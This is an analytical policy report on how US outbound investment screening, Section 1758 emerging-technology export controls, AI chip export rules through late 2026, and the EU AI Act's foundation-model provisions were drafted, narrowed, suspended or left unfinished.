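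Two more provisions determine which companies count as Chinese and which of those face stricter treatment. Under the current ownership test, a company counts if Chinese persons hold at least 50 percent of its votes, board power or equity. A company with 49 percent Chinese ownership can therefore fall outside the rule unless the Chinese government controls it in some other way. Lowering the 50 percent figure or adding a test of practical control would widen the rule for every technology. The current rule also prohibits an otherwise notifiable deal if the Chinese company appears on certain US government lists, including the Treasury's sanctions list and the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. These lists have no effect for AI while the ban covers every developer. If the Treasury restores the thresholds, the lists will again determine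 whether a developer below 10^25 operations can receive US investment. Adding more lists could then keep part of the ban in place even though the AI clause itself had narrowed.

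## Why did the 2018 US mandate on emerging technologies yield so few controls?

Congress considered screening outbound investment years before the Treasury's programme began, and chose export controls instead. The interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies. A bill from late 2017 would have let it also review joint ventures abroad in which American firms shared sensitive know-how. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's alert to clients, describes a consensus in Congress that this would burden many harmless deals and still miss the same technology if a firm sold it. So Congress told the export control agencies to find the new technologies that mattered and restrict their export, whatever the type of deal.

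The mandate is Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. By its own count, BIS has adopted 47 controls under that section. Forty-six match the lists of international export control groups. The other, the only one on AI, lapsed in January 2023.

### What Section 1758 orders

Section 1758, now section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the president to have several agencies search continually for technologies, which it calls "emerging and foundational", that are essential to national security and not already on the control lists. The agencies must consider how far other countries are developing the technology, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must include a public comment period.

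Once the US identifies a technology under the mandate, the Commerce Department must, with some exceptions, require a licence to export it to any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The State Department must also propose it to the appropriate multilateral regime, a group of countries that agree on a common control list. The relevant regimes are the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items. If a regime does not list the technology within three years, the US may decide whether to keep controlling it alone.

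Identifying a technology also means that some investors in companies that work on it must file with CFIUS. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country, so a company might need a licence before a Chinese engineer in its California office could work on it.

Akin Gump pointed out that the government would have had the same authority without Section 1758. Congress added a duty to use that authority and a report every 180 days, which the firm expected to keep the work high on the agenda. But the duty is hard to enforce because the statute does not define "emerging", "foundational" or "national security", and it sets no date by which the agencies must identify any technology. The agencies also normally had to restrict any technology they identified, so an agency afraid of restricting too much had a reason to identify very little.

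### Fourteen categories and 246 comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took its first public step in November 2018 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. The notice listed 14 categories in which the agencies would look for technologies to control: biotechnology; AI and machine learning; positioning, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing (3D printing); robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance.

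The AI category alone had 11 entries, including neural networks, computer vision, natural language processing, game playing and AI chipsets, and none had a technical limit. BIS asked the public how to define an emerging technology, which criteria should identify the important ones, and how controls would affect American leadership. The notice had no operative clauses, so it is a poor baseline for measuring how much the controls narrowed. The gap between its 14 categories and the later controls shows how much of the ambition went unfulfilled, although no legal text was cut.

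BIS at first allowed 30 days for comments, then extended the deadline to 10 January 2019, and received 246 responses. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018), published the same day as the notice, complained that the agency had allowed 60 days on much simpler questions. The firm also offered commenters a sample definition under which a technology would have to meet all four conditions, including that it be "not available in or otherwise being developed in foreign countries". Most of the notice's AI category would have failed that condition, including machine translation, which companies in several countries were developing.

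Some commenters wanted more control, asking for end-use controls on certain high-end AI chips, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2019 the chair of a U.S. Senate hearing still expected a "raft of export control regulation" from the Commerce Department.

### What BIS adopted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division*, a page on the agency's website, lists every control that BIS attributes to Section 1758.

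| Published | Items | Regime | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 5 | Wassenaar | Microwave transistors, software for recovery from electromagnetic pulses, post-quantum cryptography, underwater acoustic systems, space launch equipment |
| January 2020 | 1 | None | Software for training neural networks on geospatial images (expired January 2023) |
| June 2020 | 25 | Australia Group | 24 precursor chemicals, single-use cultivation chambers |
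| October 2020 | 6 | Wassenaar | Suborbital craft, police monitoring software, tools for extracting data from devices, wafer-finishing technology, lithography software, hybrid machine tools |
| October 2021 | 1 | Australia Group | Software for nucleic acid synthesisers |
| August 2022 | 4 | Wassenaar | Two semiconductor substrates, software for designing advanced chips, pressure gain combustion |
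| January 2023 | 4 | Australia Group | Marine toxins |
| December 2024 | 1 | Australia Group | Peptide synthesisers |

The total of 47 makes the programme look broader than it was. More than half of it is one batch of 24 chemicals, which, as Rafaelof observes, does not appear to relate to any of the 14 categories. If the chemicals count as one item and the toxins as another, the total falls to 21. None of the 46 multilateral items is an AI model or a tool for training one. The closest are the programs for designing and making advanced chips. Separate rules began to control AI chips in 2022, and a 2026 chip rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security cites Section 1753, a different part of the Act, as its authority.

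The tally also omits some controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* reports that in September 2024 BIS imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and equipment for 3D-printing metal parts. Two of the 14 categories therefore have substantial controls that BIS does not attribute to the mandate.

It is harder to say how many of the 46 items BIS simply copied from a regime. Wassenaar had agreed to the August 2022 items the previous December, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, so the regime clearly came first. But BIS published its own proposals for the nucleic acid software and the marine toxins before it adopted them as Australia Group items, so the US may have led in those cases and waited for its allies.

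Two assessments from 2021 show how much depends on whether such items count. In June, Rafaelof concluded that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". In September, Wolf (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, credited the Trump administration with more than 35 new controls on emerging technologies, all made through the regimes. Wolf had run export controls at Commerce from 2010 to 2017 and was by then a partner at Akin Gump, though he was speaking for himself. He quoted the Act's statement that Congress wanted these efforts to be "in addition to traditional efforts" to update the regimes' lists, which weakens the case for counting those controls.

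### One AI control, from category to expiry

The 2018 notice listed computer vision and gave object recognition and image understanding as examples. Fourteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) restricted one kind of program within that field. The control covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to analyse geospatial imagery (such as satellite photographs) and point clouds (three-dimensional scans). The program also had to do all of the following:

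- give users a graphical interface in which to mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples;
- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples;
- train the network to detect the object from those examples;
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

A developer could escape the control by changing any one of these features. For example, a program with no graphical interface that read its examples from a file could train the same network on the same satellite images without a licence under this entry. BIS justified the control by the "significant military or intelligence advantage" that such software might provide. An army analysing satellite photographs gets that advantage with or without a graphical interface, so the definition missed much of the danger it was meant to address.

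Within those limits, the control was strict. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for the US government. BIS had put the software in a temporary class created in 2012 for items not yet on the main control list. A control in this class lasts a year, and BIS can extend it twice if the US has asked an export control regime to adopt it.

The US proposed the control to Wassenaar within the first year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, so BIS extended the control until January 2023. The head of BIS could have extended it again by finding that an extension served national security or foreign policy, but the control expired. According to the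 agency's website, the US "did not obtain consensus" at Wassenaar. The software returned to default status, in which exporters generally need a licence only for embargoed countries and prohibited buyers or uses.

It is doubtful that even this one AI control resulted from the mandate. The 2020 rule did not cite Section 1758, and Rafaelof notes that BIS never linked it to the emerging technologies list. By 2022 BIS was describing the control as "consistent with" the section, and the agency now includes it in the tally.

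### The labels go, and the list still stalls

In September 2021 the acting head of BIS, Jeremy Pelter, told the commission that he took its criticism seriously but that the agency would not abandon multilateral work just to publish controls faster, the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported. That November the commission urged Congress to create a group under the defence secretary to identify the most sensitive technologies, according to a blog post co-written by Alex Cotoia, a compliance consultant.

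In May 2022, BIS announced that it would stop sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and would call them all "Section 1758 technologies". The announcement came in what Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* calls an otherwise routine proposal on marine toxins. BIS said it was difficult to draw "meaningful and functional distinctions" between the two (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). The law had never required it to do so, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the Act treats both kinds alike and that sorting them had sometimes delayed controls.

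BIS added controls more slowly after it dropped the labels, which suggests that the labels were not the main obstacle. Counting the chemicals as one subject and the toxins as another, BIS added 14 multilateral subjects in the three years before the change and six in the four and a half years since. Four of those six had already passed Wassenaar before BIS announced the change.

The spring 2025 regulatory agenda of BIS listed a request for comments on brain-computer interfaces, another on proposed Section 1758 controls, and a new proposed rule called "Section 1758 Technologies Controls", due that December, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that an interim final rule named "Critical Technologies Controls"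 reached the White House for review on 4 June 2026. This appears to be the same rule as the one due in December, but its official description names no technology. The BIS website has been updated at least as recently as August 2026, yet it lists no Section 1758 control later than December 2024 and none on brain-computer interfaces. If BIS issues the rule in interim final form, there will be no public proposal to compare it with.

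Controls on surveillance technology, the last of the 14 categories, are also unfinished. BIS proposed a control on facial recognition in 2024, and Senator Ron Wyden's office was still calling for changes to the final version in an August 2026 letter.

### Competing explanations

Wolf blames the lack of a clear goal more than the lack of definitions for "emerging" and "foundational". Engineers can take a missile apart and list the components, software and know-how that went into it, and the allies can then control everything on the list. Nobody can do that with AI, which consists largely of know-how and widely available tools that cross borders every day. Wolf argues that until a government decides which threat it wants to stop, it cannot know what to look for, and critics cannot know whether BIS is too slow. This is persuasive for a category as broad as "neural networks and deep learning",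 but less so as an excuse for adopting nothing on AI after 2020, because the satellite-image rule showed that the agencies could identify and describe a specific AI product when they wanted to.

BIS's preference for acting with allies is the explanation that best fits the tally. The export control regimes decide by consensus, and Wassenaar has more than 40 members, including Russia. Wassenaar's criteria exclude general commercial components, and none of the regimes has a mandate to address strategic rivalry with China, which was much of Congress's concern. An agency that acted only when the regimes did would almost inevitably control the same kinds of items. However, BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022 without waiting for a regime, which further suggests that its power to act did not come from Section 1758.

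Delay inside the government is well documented. The advisory committee meant to help identify technologies first met under its new mandate in May 2020, 21 months after the Act. BIS did not ask the public about foundational technologies until August 2020, and by June 2021 it had published nothing further on the 54 comments it received. Rafaelof suggested that Congress consider working with the department's inspector general to investigate the delay. The dates alone are not enough to determine whether the agencies disagreed, lacked staff or were content to wait.

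Industry's influence is the hardest factor to establish. The outcome resembles what Akin Gump's sample definition would have produced, but a cautious agency applying the statute's criteria might have reached the same result. Apart from the control on satellite-image software, BIS adopted no AI control under the mandate that can be compared with an earlier draft. If companies persuaded officials to leave the rest of the field uncontrolled, they did so before there was a draft to change.

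The short list may also have been the right one. Wolf argues that when only the US controls a product, foreign competitors take the sales and spend the income on research, while the target country still gets the product. Announcing plans early can also push companies to move their work abroad. Congress shared some of this concern, since the Act says that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. The satellite-image control fits this argument, as the US failed to win Wassenaar's agreement to it in three years. Judging whether the control hurt American sellers or denied anything to a foreign army would require data on licences and on what buyers used instead.

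Rafaelof replies that the lack of a list also did harm. Exports of the technologies under review continued freely. Foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020, and clear definitions would probably have forced some of those investors to file with CFIUS. Companies and investors also had to guess which technologies a future list might include, so some of them faced uncertainty while the country gained no protection.

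The defence is strong for methods such as machine translation, which other countries were already developing. It does not justify leaving out products in which the US had a clear lead, and the tally cannot show how many of those there were. Wolf himself recommended that the US persuade small groups of allies that make each technology to adopt the same controls, rather than simply wait for the regimes. BIS has since moved in that direction. Its 2025 agenda included controls on metal powders for 3D printing and on some chipmaking equipment, which it described as "consistent with controls implemented by international partners". These controls did not cover AI software.

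## What happened to US rules on AI chips after they were published?

Since it began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, BIS has issued most of its chip rules in interim final form. After publishing such a rule, it can narrow it by suspending it, declining to enforce it, rescinding it, or granting licences it used to refuse. It did all four between May 2025 and November 2026. But on 19 November 2026, the day it rescinded the broadest of the old rules, it also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres, which it had treated as outside its rules since at least 2009.

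| Measure | Made public | In force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule | Published January 2025 | On paper only | Mostly rescinded |
| Affiliates rule | Published September 2025 | About six weeks | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Nvidia disclosed it in April 2025 | From April 2025 | Licence still needed, reviewed case by case |
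| New licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 | President's announcement December 2025, rule January 2026 | From January 2026 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Proposed January 2024 | Never | No final rule appears to have followed |
| Reports by developers of large models | Proposed September 2024 | Never | No final rule appears to have followed |
| Remote access rule | Published 19 November 2026 | From the same day | In force, with time for existing services to comply |

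### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, five days before President Biden left office. Until then, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to only some countries. The new rule extended the requirement to the whole world but exempted much of the trade through exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers.

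Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused. All other countries, such as Switzerland and India, could buy limited amounts. BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. A buyer in these countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Larger buyers needed a licence or special status as an approved data centre operator.

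BIS also added a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The control covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private.

Exporters had 120 days to prepare, until 15 May 2025. Two days before that, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS planned to propose a replacement in August 2025, but did not do so that month. The old text therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 22 months, and exporters could not be sure whether the parts that restated earlier guidance still applied. The November 2026 rescission removed the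 country tiers and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for chipmakers and the worldwide reach of a provision that puts foreign-made chips under US control if they were made with American technology.

This was a large narrowing relative to the published text, since the licence requirement fell from every country to a few dozen. But it hardly changed what exporters had to do, because officials abandoned the rule before its compliance date. The change of government is a simpler explanation than any defect in the rule, since the officials who abandoned it had not written it. Chipmakers and allies had also protested against the rule, and the timing alone cannot separate the two influences.

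Dropping the cap on chips for Swiss hospitals and banks was probably a correction, since it would have caught mostly harmless business that had little to do with China. But the rule also required some buyers in the allied countries to certify that they would not pass computing power outside that group, even by renting it out over the internet, according to a Hogan Lovells article on JD Supra. When BIS dropped the rule, it dropped this requirement too, and Chinese companies could keep renting abroad the chips they could not import.

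### Six weeks of the affiliates rule

The Entity List names particular organisations. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that for years the list's restrictions extended only to parts of a listed company that were not "legally distinct" from it, such as branch offices, so a listed company could set up a separate subsidiary and buy through that. On 30 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), under which any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, counting their holdings together, would automatically face the same restrictions. If two listed firms held 30 and 25 percent of a parts supplier in Singapore, exporters had to treat the supplier as listed even though it was not named on the list.

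In late October 2025 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce on 23 September 2026, with both governments still exploring a larger deal. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the rule's suspension to the same date, 10 January 2027. On the day the suspension's extension took effect, Beijing extended suspensions of its own, including that of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

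This is the clearest case of a control that shrank for reasons outside the rulemaking record. BIS said in the extension that it had not considered the public comments on the rule and would leave them for later rulemakings. The same administration wrote and suspended the rule, so a change of government cannot explain the reversal, though it might explain the reversal of the AI Diffusion rule. The exchange with Beijing explains it well, but it is unclear whether officials intended from the start to use the rule as leverage.

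If BIS takes no action by 10 January, the suspension ends and the 50 percent test comes back. The control on satellite-image software had the opposite default and lapsed unless renewed. A suspension with an end date forces officials to decide again in public, although so far they have decided the same way both times.

### Licences for the H20 and the H200

The government reversed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China through licensing decisions, without changing the published regulations. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese buyers to stay within earlier performance limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that it would need a licence to export the chip to China, which in effect blocked sales. BIS can impose such a requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule or inviting comment, and the public learned of this one because Nvidia had to warn its investors.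 In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales to China.

The H200 has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would deny any application to send one to China. In December 2025 the president announced that he would allow sales to approved customers. BIS published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) on 15 January 2026, nine months after the government blocked the H20. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided that they were already on sale in the United States.

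The rule attached conditions, which the law firm Pillsbury sets out in a client alert:

- A laboratory in the United States, free of Chinese control, must test samples from each batch.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must show how it will protect the chips and screen its own customers, so that nobody without permission can use them remotely.

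The cap is half of a chip's US shipments, so it depends on American demand. If a chipmaker had shipped 600,000 units of a model to American users, it could seek licences to ship up to 300,000 to China. The cap stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips, which makes it somewhat more restrictive as the chip ages. But the largest AI companies are in the United States and buy enormous quantities, so the cap is generous for a popular chip.

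Comparing the rules line by line is of limited use here because the item, the destination and the need for a licence all stayed the same. Only officials' initial stance toward applications changed. BIS does not publish its decisions on individual applications, and the January text is compatible with no sales at all or with hundreds of thousands of chips, so measuring this narrowing requires shipment data more than regulations. The change clearly affects the control's target, because the control was meant to keep China from obtaining advanced computing power, which these chips supply. Defenders of the change could answer that Chinese buyers who depend on American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones. That is an argument for a different policy on the same danger, and it is hard to test without knowing how many Chinese developers would otherwise have gone without advanced chips.

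### Two proposals that stopped

BIS published drafts of two AI rules in 2024, and neither appears to have become final. The January draft would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The rule would not have barred any customers or required a licence.

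The September proposal would have required developers in the United States to report to BIS every quarter on their training plans, security and safety test results if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or build a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. It was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Export Compliance Daily found the reporting rule still listed at the final stage in the BIS agenda for spring 2025. That is weak evidence that BIS intended to finish it, since BIS promised the successor to the AI Diffusion rule for August in the same agenda.

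The proposals have no final text, so the narrowing is total when measured against them. This differs from a cut made in response to comments because nobody had to defend dropping a clause. The proposals also never bound anyone, so BIS could leave them on an agenda without having to suspend or rescind them.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The counter-example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect the day it was published. Press reports about it had been appearing for months. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that the government was considering the rule. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that officials might share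 with industry as early as September. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the rule's exemptions were in the first draft.

The rule was also unusual in that, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury is also now proposing the ban on investment in Chinese AI, the other of the two widest controls of late 2026.

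A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia without receiving any goods. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly works around this position by requiring a licence for the chips that the data centre needs, depending on who will use them.

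Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The control therefore covers the subsidiary in Singapore because its parent is Chinese, even if the parent is not listed itself, whereas the affiliates rule would have reached the subsidiary only through a listed owner.

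The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand lawfully bought chips to serve local banks, and two years later signed a large contract with a Chinese AI developer, the operator would need a licence for that change of use. Morrison Foerster adds that the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply, so chips built into a foreign-made server are still covered.

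The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, added up across a data centre or across several "linked" ones that share work as a single system. That is about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. It limits capacity but not time, so a customer can use the permitted amount all year.

At the 16-bit precision common in training, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at full speed. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that, training takes about five and a half weeks for a model of 10^24 operations, a little over a year for 10^25, and more than ten years for 10^26. A Chinese developer renting just under the threshold could therefore train a model in the Treasury's notice tier for investment in a couple of months, but could not come near the largest models. The threshold fits the stated aim of denying China the computing power to train advanced models, as long as developers cannot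 combine several allowances. The clause on linked data centres is meant to prevent this. It should work against one large training run, which needs constant fast communication between sites, but it is weaker against a company that rents 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres to serve chatbot users or train ten small models.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat. That is true of the software, but the chips that run it can do other work. A video platform that rents 5,000 of them to rank clips could use some at quiet hours to train a general model. That change of use would need a licence, but the data centre's operator would have to notice it first. How easily it could go unnoticed depends on how closely operators watch their customers,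 and the rule does require them to investigate who those customers are.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to any customer in five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule came amid scrutiny of Alice Huang of Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips. Huang reportedly helped to broker $12 billion of deals between the two companies, and some of the chips may have reached China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser.

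Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Other licence requirements still apply. An American cloud company can fill a site in Johor with the newest chips without a licence, unless it knows that the site will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. A Malaysian competitor there needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian. The distinction makes supervision easier, since US authorities can punish an American parent directly, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

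### How far the new rule reaches

The November rule is narrower than the AI Diffusion rule in most respects but much wider than the controls BIS was enforcing. The following cases show where the three attempts differ; a thousand H100s count as about 16 million TPP.

| Case | AI Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Cloud proposal of 2024 (never final) | Remote access rule of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s go to a Swiss firm with European customers | Licence or approved status | Nothing | Nothing |
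| The same chips go to a Malaysian firm with local customers | Licence or approved status | Nothing | Licence |
| The same chips go to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia | Licence or approved status | Identity checks on foreign customers | Reports by the exporter |
| A Japanese firm rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Possible breach of the firm's undertaking | Nothing, unless it resells an American service | Licence |
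| A data centre in Texas rents 2,000 H100s to the same developer | No licence for the rental | Identity checks, and reports on some training | Apparently nothing |
| A US developer sends the private weights of a 10^26 model to a Brazilian firm | Licence | Nothing | Nothing |

The November rule does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and BIS describes its subject as overseas data centres. A Chinese developer may therefore face stricter rules when renting chips in Tokyo than in Dallas. Officials can monitor and pressure American operators in other ways, and renting thousands of chips to a Chinese laboratory from American soil would be very politically damaging, but neither of these imposes a legal duty on operators. The 2024 proposal would have covered this case, although it was much weaker on paper because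 it would not have stopped anyone.

No rule now specifically restricts the export of model weights. A developer worried mainly about theft or sale of the finished model would therefore consider the 2025 text stronger, whatever the new rule does about training.

### Ways the November rule could still shrink

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short a time to count it as a control that kept its scope. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites are worth commenting on. BIS will review licence applications case by case, the same approach that made H200 sales possible, so it could approve most of them without changing the text of the rule.

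Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a threat to their next shipment of chips, and it does not clearly make their present service unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and operators have a decent argument, based on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, that they broke no rule.

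The truce with Beijing may matter more. It expires on 10 January 2027, before the comment period closes and before existing data centres must have their licences, and BIS suspended its affiliates rule as part of the last truce. But the government issued the remote access rule ten days after it extended that suspension, so the truce has not kept it from adding controls. In the rule, the government also threatens third countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system, which gives Washington something to bargain with besides the rule itself.

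Congress could take some of these choices away from the agency. In early December it was weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026). BIS cannot suspend a statute with a notice of a few pages, as it did the affiliates rule. But export control statutes usually leave licensing decisions to the executive, so how well a statute protected the controls would depend on whether Congress wrote the conditions for approving a sale into the law.

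## What happened to the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models?

Most changes to the EU's rules for foundation models came while its institutions were still negotiating the legislation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules. The rules that became law are narrower than the text Parliament passed in June 2023, mainly because only the developers of the largest models have to test their models and reduce the risks. A law that amended the Act in July 2026 delayed or cut several other parts but left model developers' duties almost unchanged.

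### The versions before November 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose. A program for screening job applicants, for instance, was high-risk, and its maker would have had to meet a long list of requirements. A model that could screen applicants, translate novels and write code had no single purpose, and the proposal contained no rules for it.

The Council's early drafts gave general purpose AI systems their own article. The version that the French presidency circulated in May 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022) covered systems meant for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition and translation. Apart from the Act's bans and transparency rules, these systems had to comply only with a new Article 4b. A commenter in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought an early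 Council draft would let companies avoid checks on the systems that most needed them, but that a separate article also gave lawmakers a place to put tailored duties.

The Council's agreed position of December 2022 went further on paper. The European Commission's *General Approach on AI Act* explains that some high-risk requirements would extend to a general-purpose system that another company might build into a high-risk one, but only after an implementing act (secondary legislation that the Commission drafts) had specified how. The think tank Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* says the governments kept these clauses unchanged from a Czech draft of September. The position is a poor baseline because nobody had written the implementing act, so the duties could have turned out heavier than those in the final Act, or close to nothing.

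ChatGPT appeared a week before ministers settled that position, and Parliament had six more months to respond to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its own text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This text regulated the model itself, before anyone built a product on it. Inside Privacy's legal blog post *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Article 28b set out what developers had to do before releasing such a model. It had no size limit, and it applied whether the developer sold the model alone, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence, according to the law firm Sidley's client note *European Parliament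 Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

### Three governments ask for self-regulation

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to find a text that both Parliament and the governments could accept. It proposed tiers, with light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most capable. Italy, France and Germany rejected that approach in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a two-page position paper circulated on 18 November.

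The three governments argued that the risk lies in the uses of AI and not in the technology, and they opposed writing "un-tested norms" for models into law. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document listing facts such as the model's size, intended use, known limits and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency part of the code and did not correct the breaches. The paper also opposed the two tiers, without giving a reason.

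The complaint about untested rules was partly justified. In 2023 no agreed method existed for evaluating foundation models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had still not requested European standards for them. The case against sanctions was weaker, since without them a developer could have ignored the code for years and risked only its reputation.

The Agence Europe news report *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn and said a compromise based on tiers now seemed less likely. Three days before the paper, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had wondered whether moving the rules out of the text and into later implementing acts might unblock the talks, but added that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

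Ten days after the paper, the Spanish presidency sent governments a new draft, which the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) describes as containing "only very limited obligations". The draft kept the tiers. The upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Every developer would have to evaluate its models, document them, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training content and mark AI-generated output so that software could detect it. Developers in the upper tier would also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. The presidency asked governments whether to put energy measurement into codes of practice and whether to exempt open-source models.

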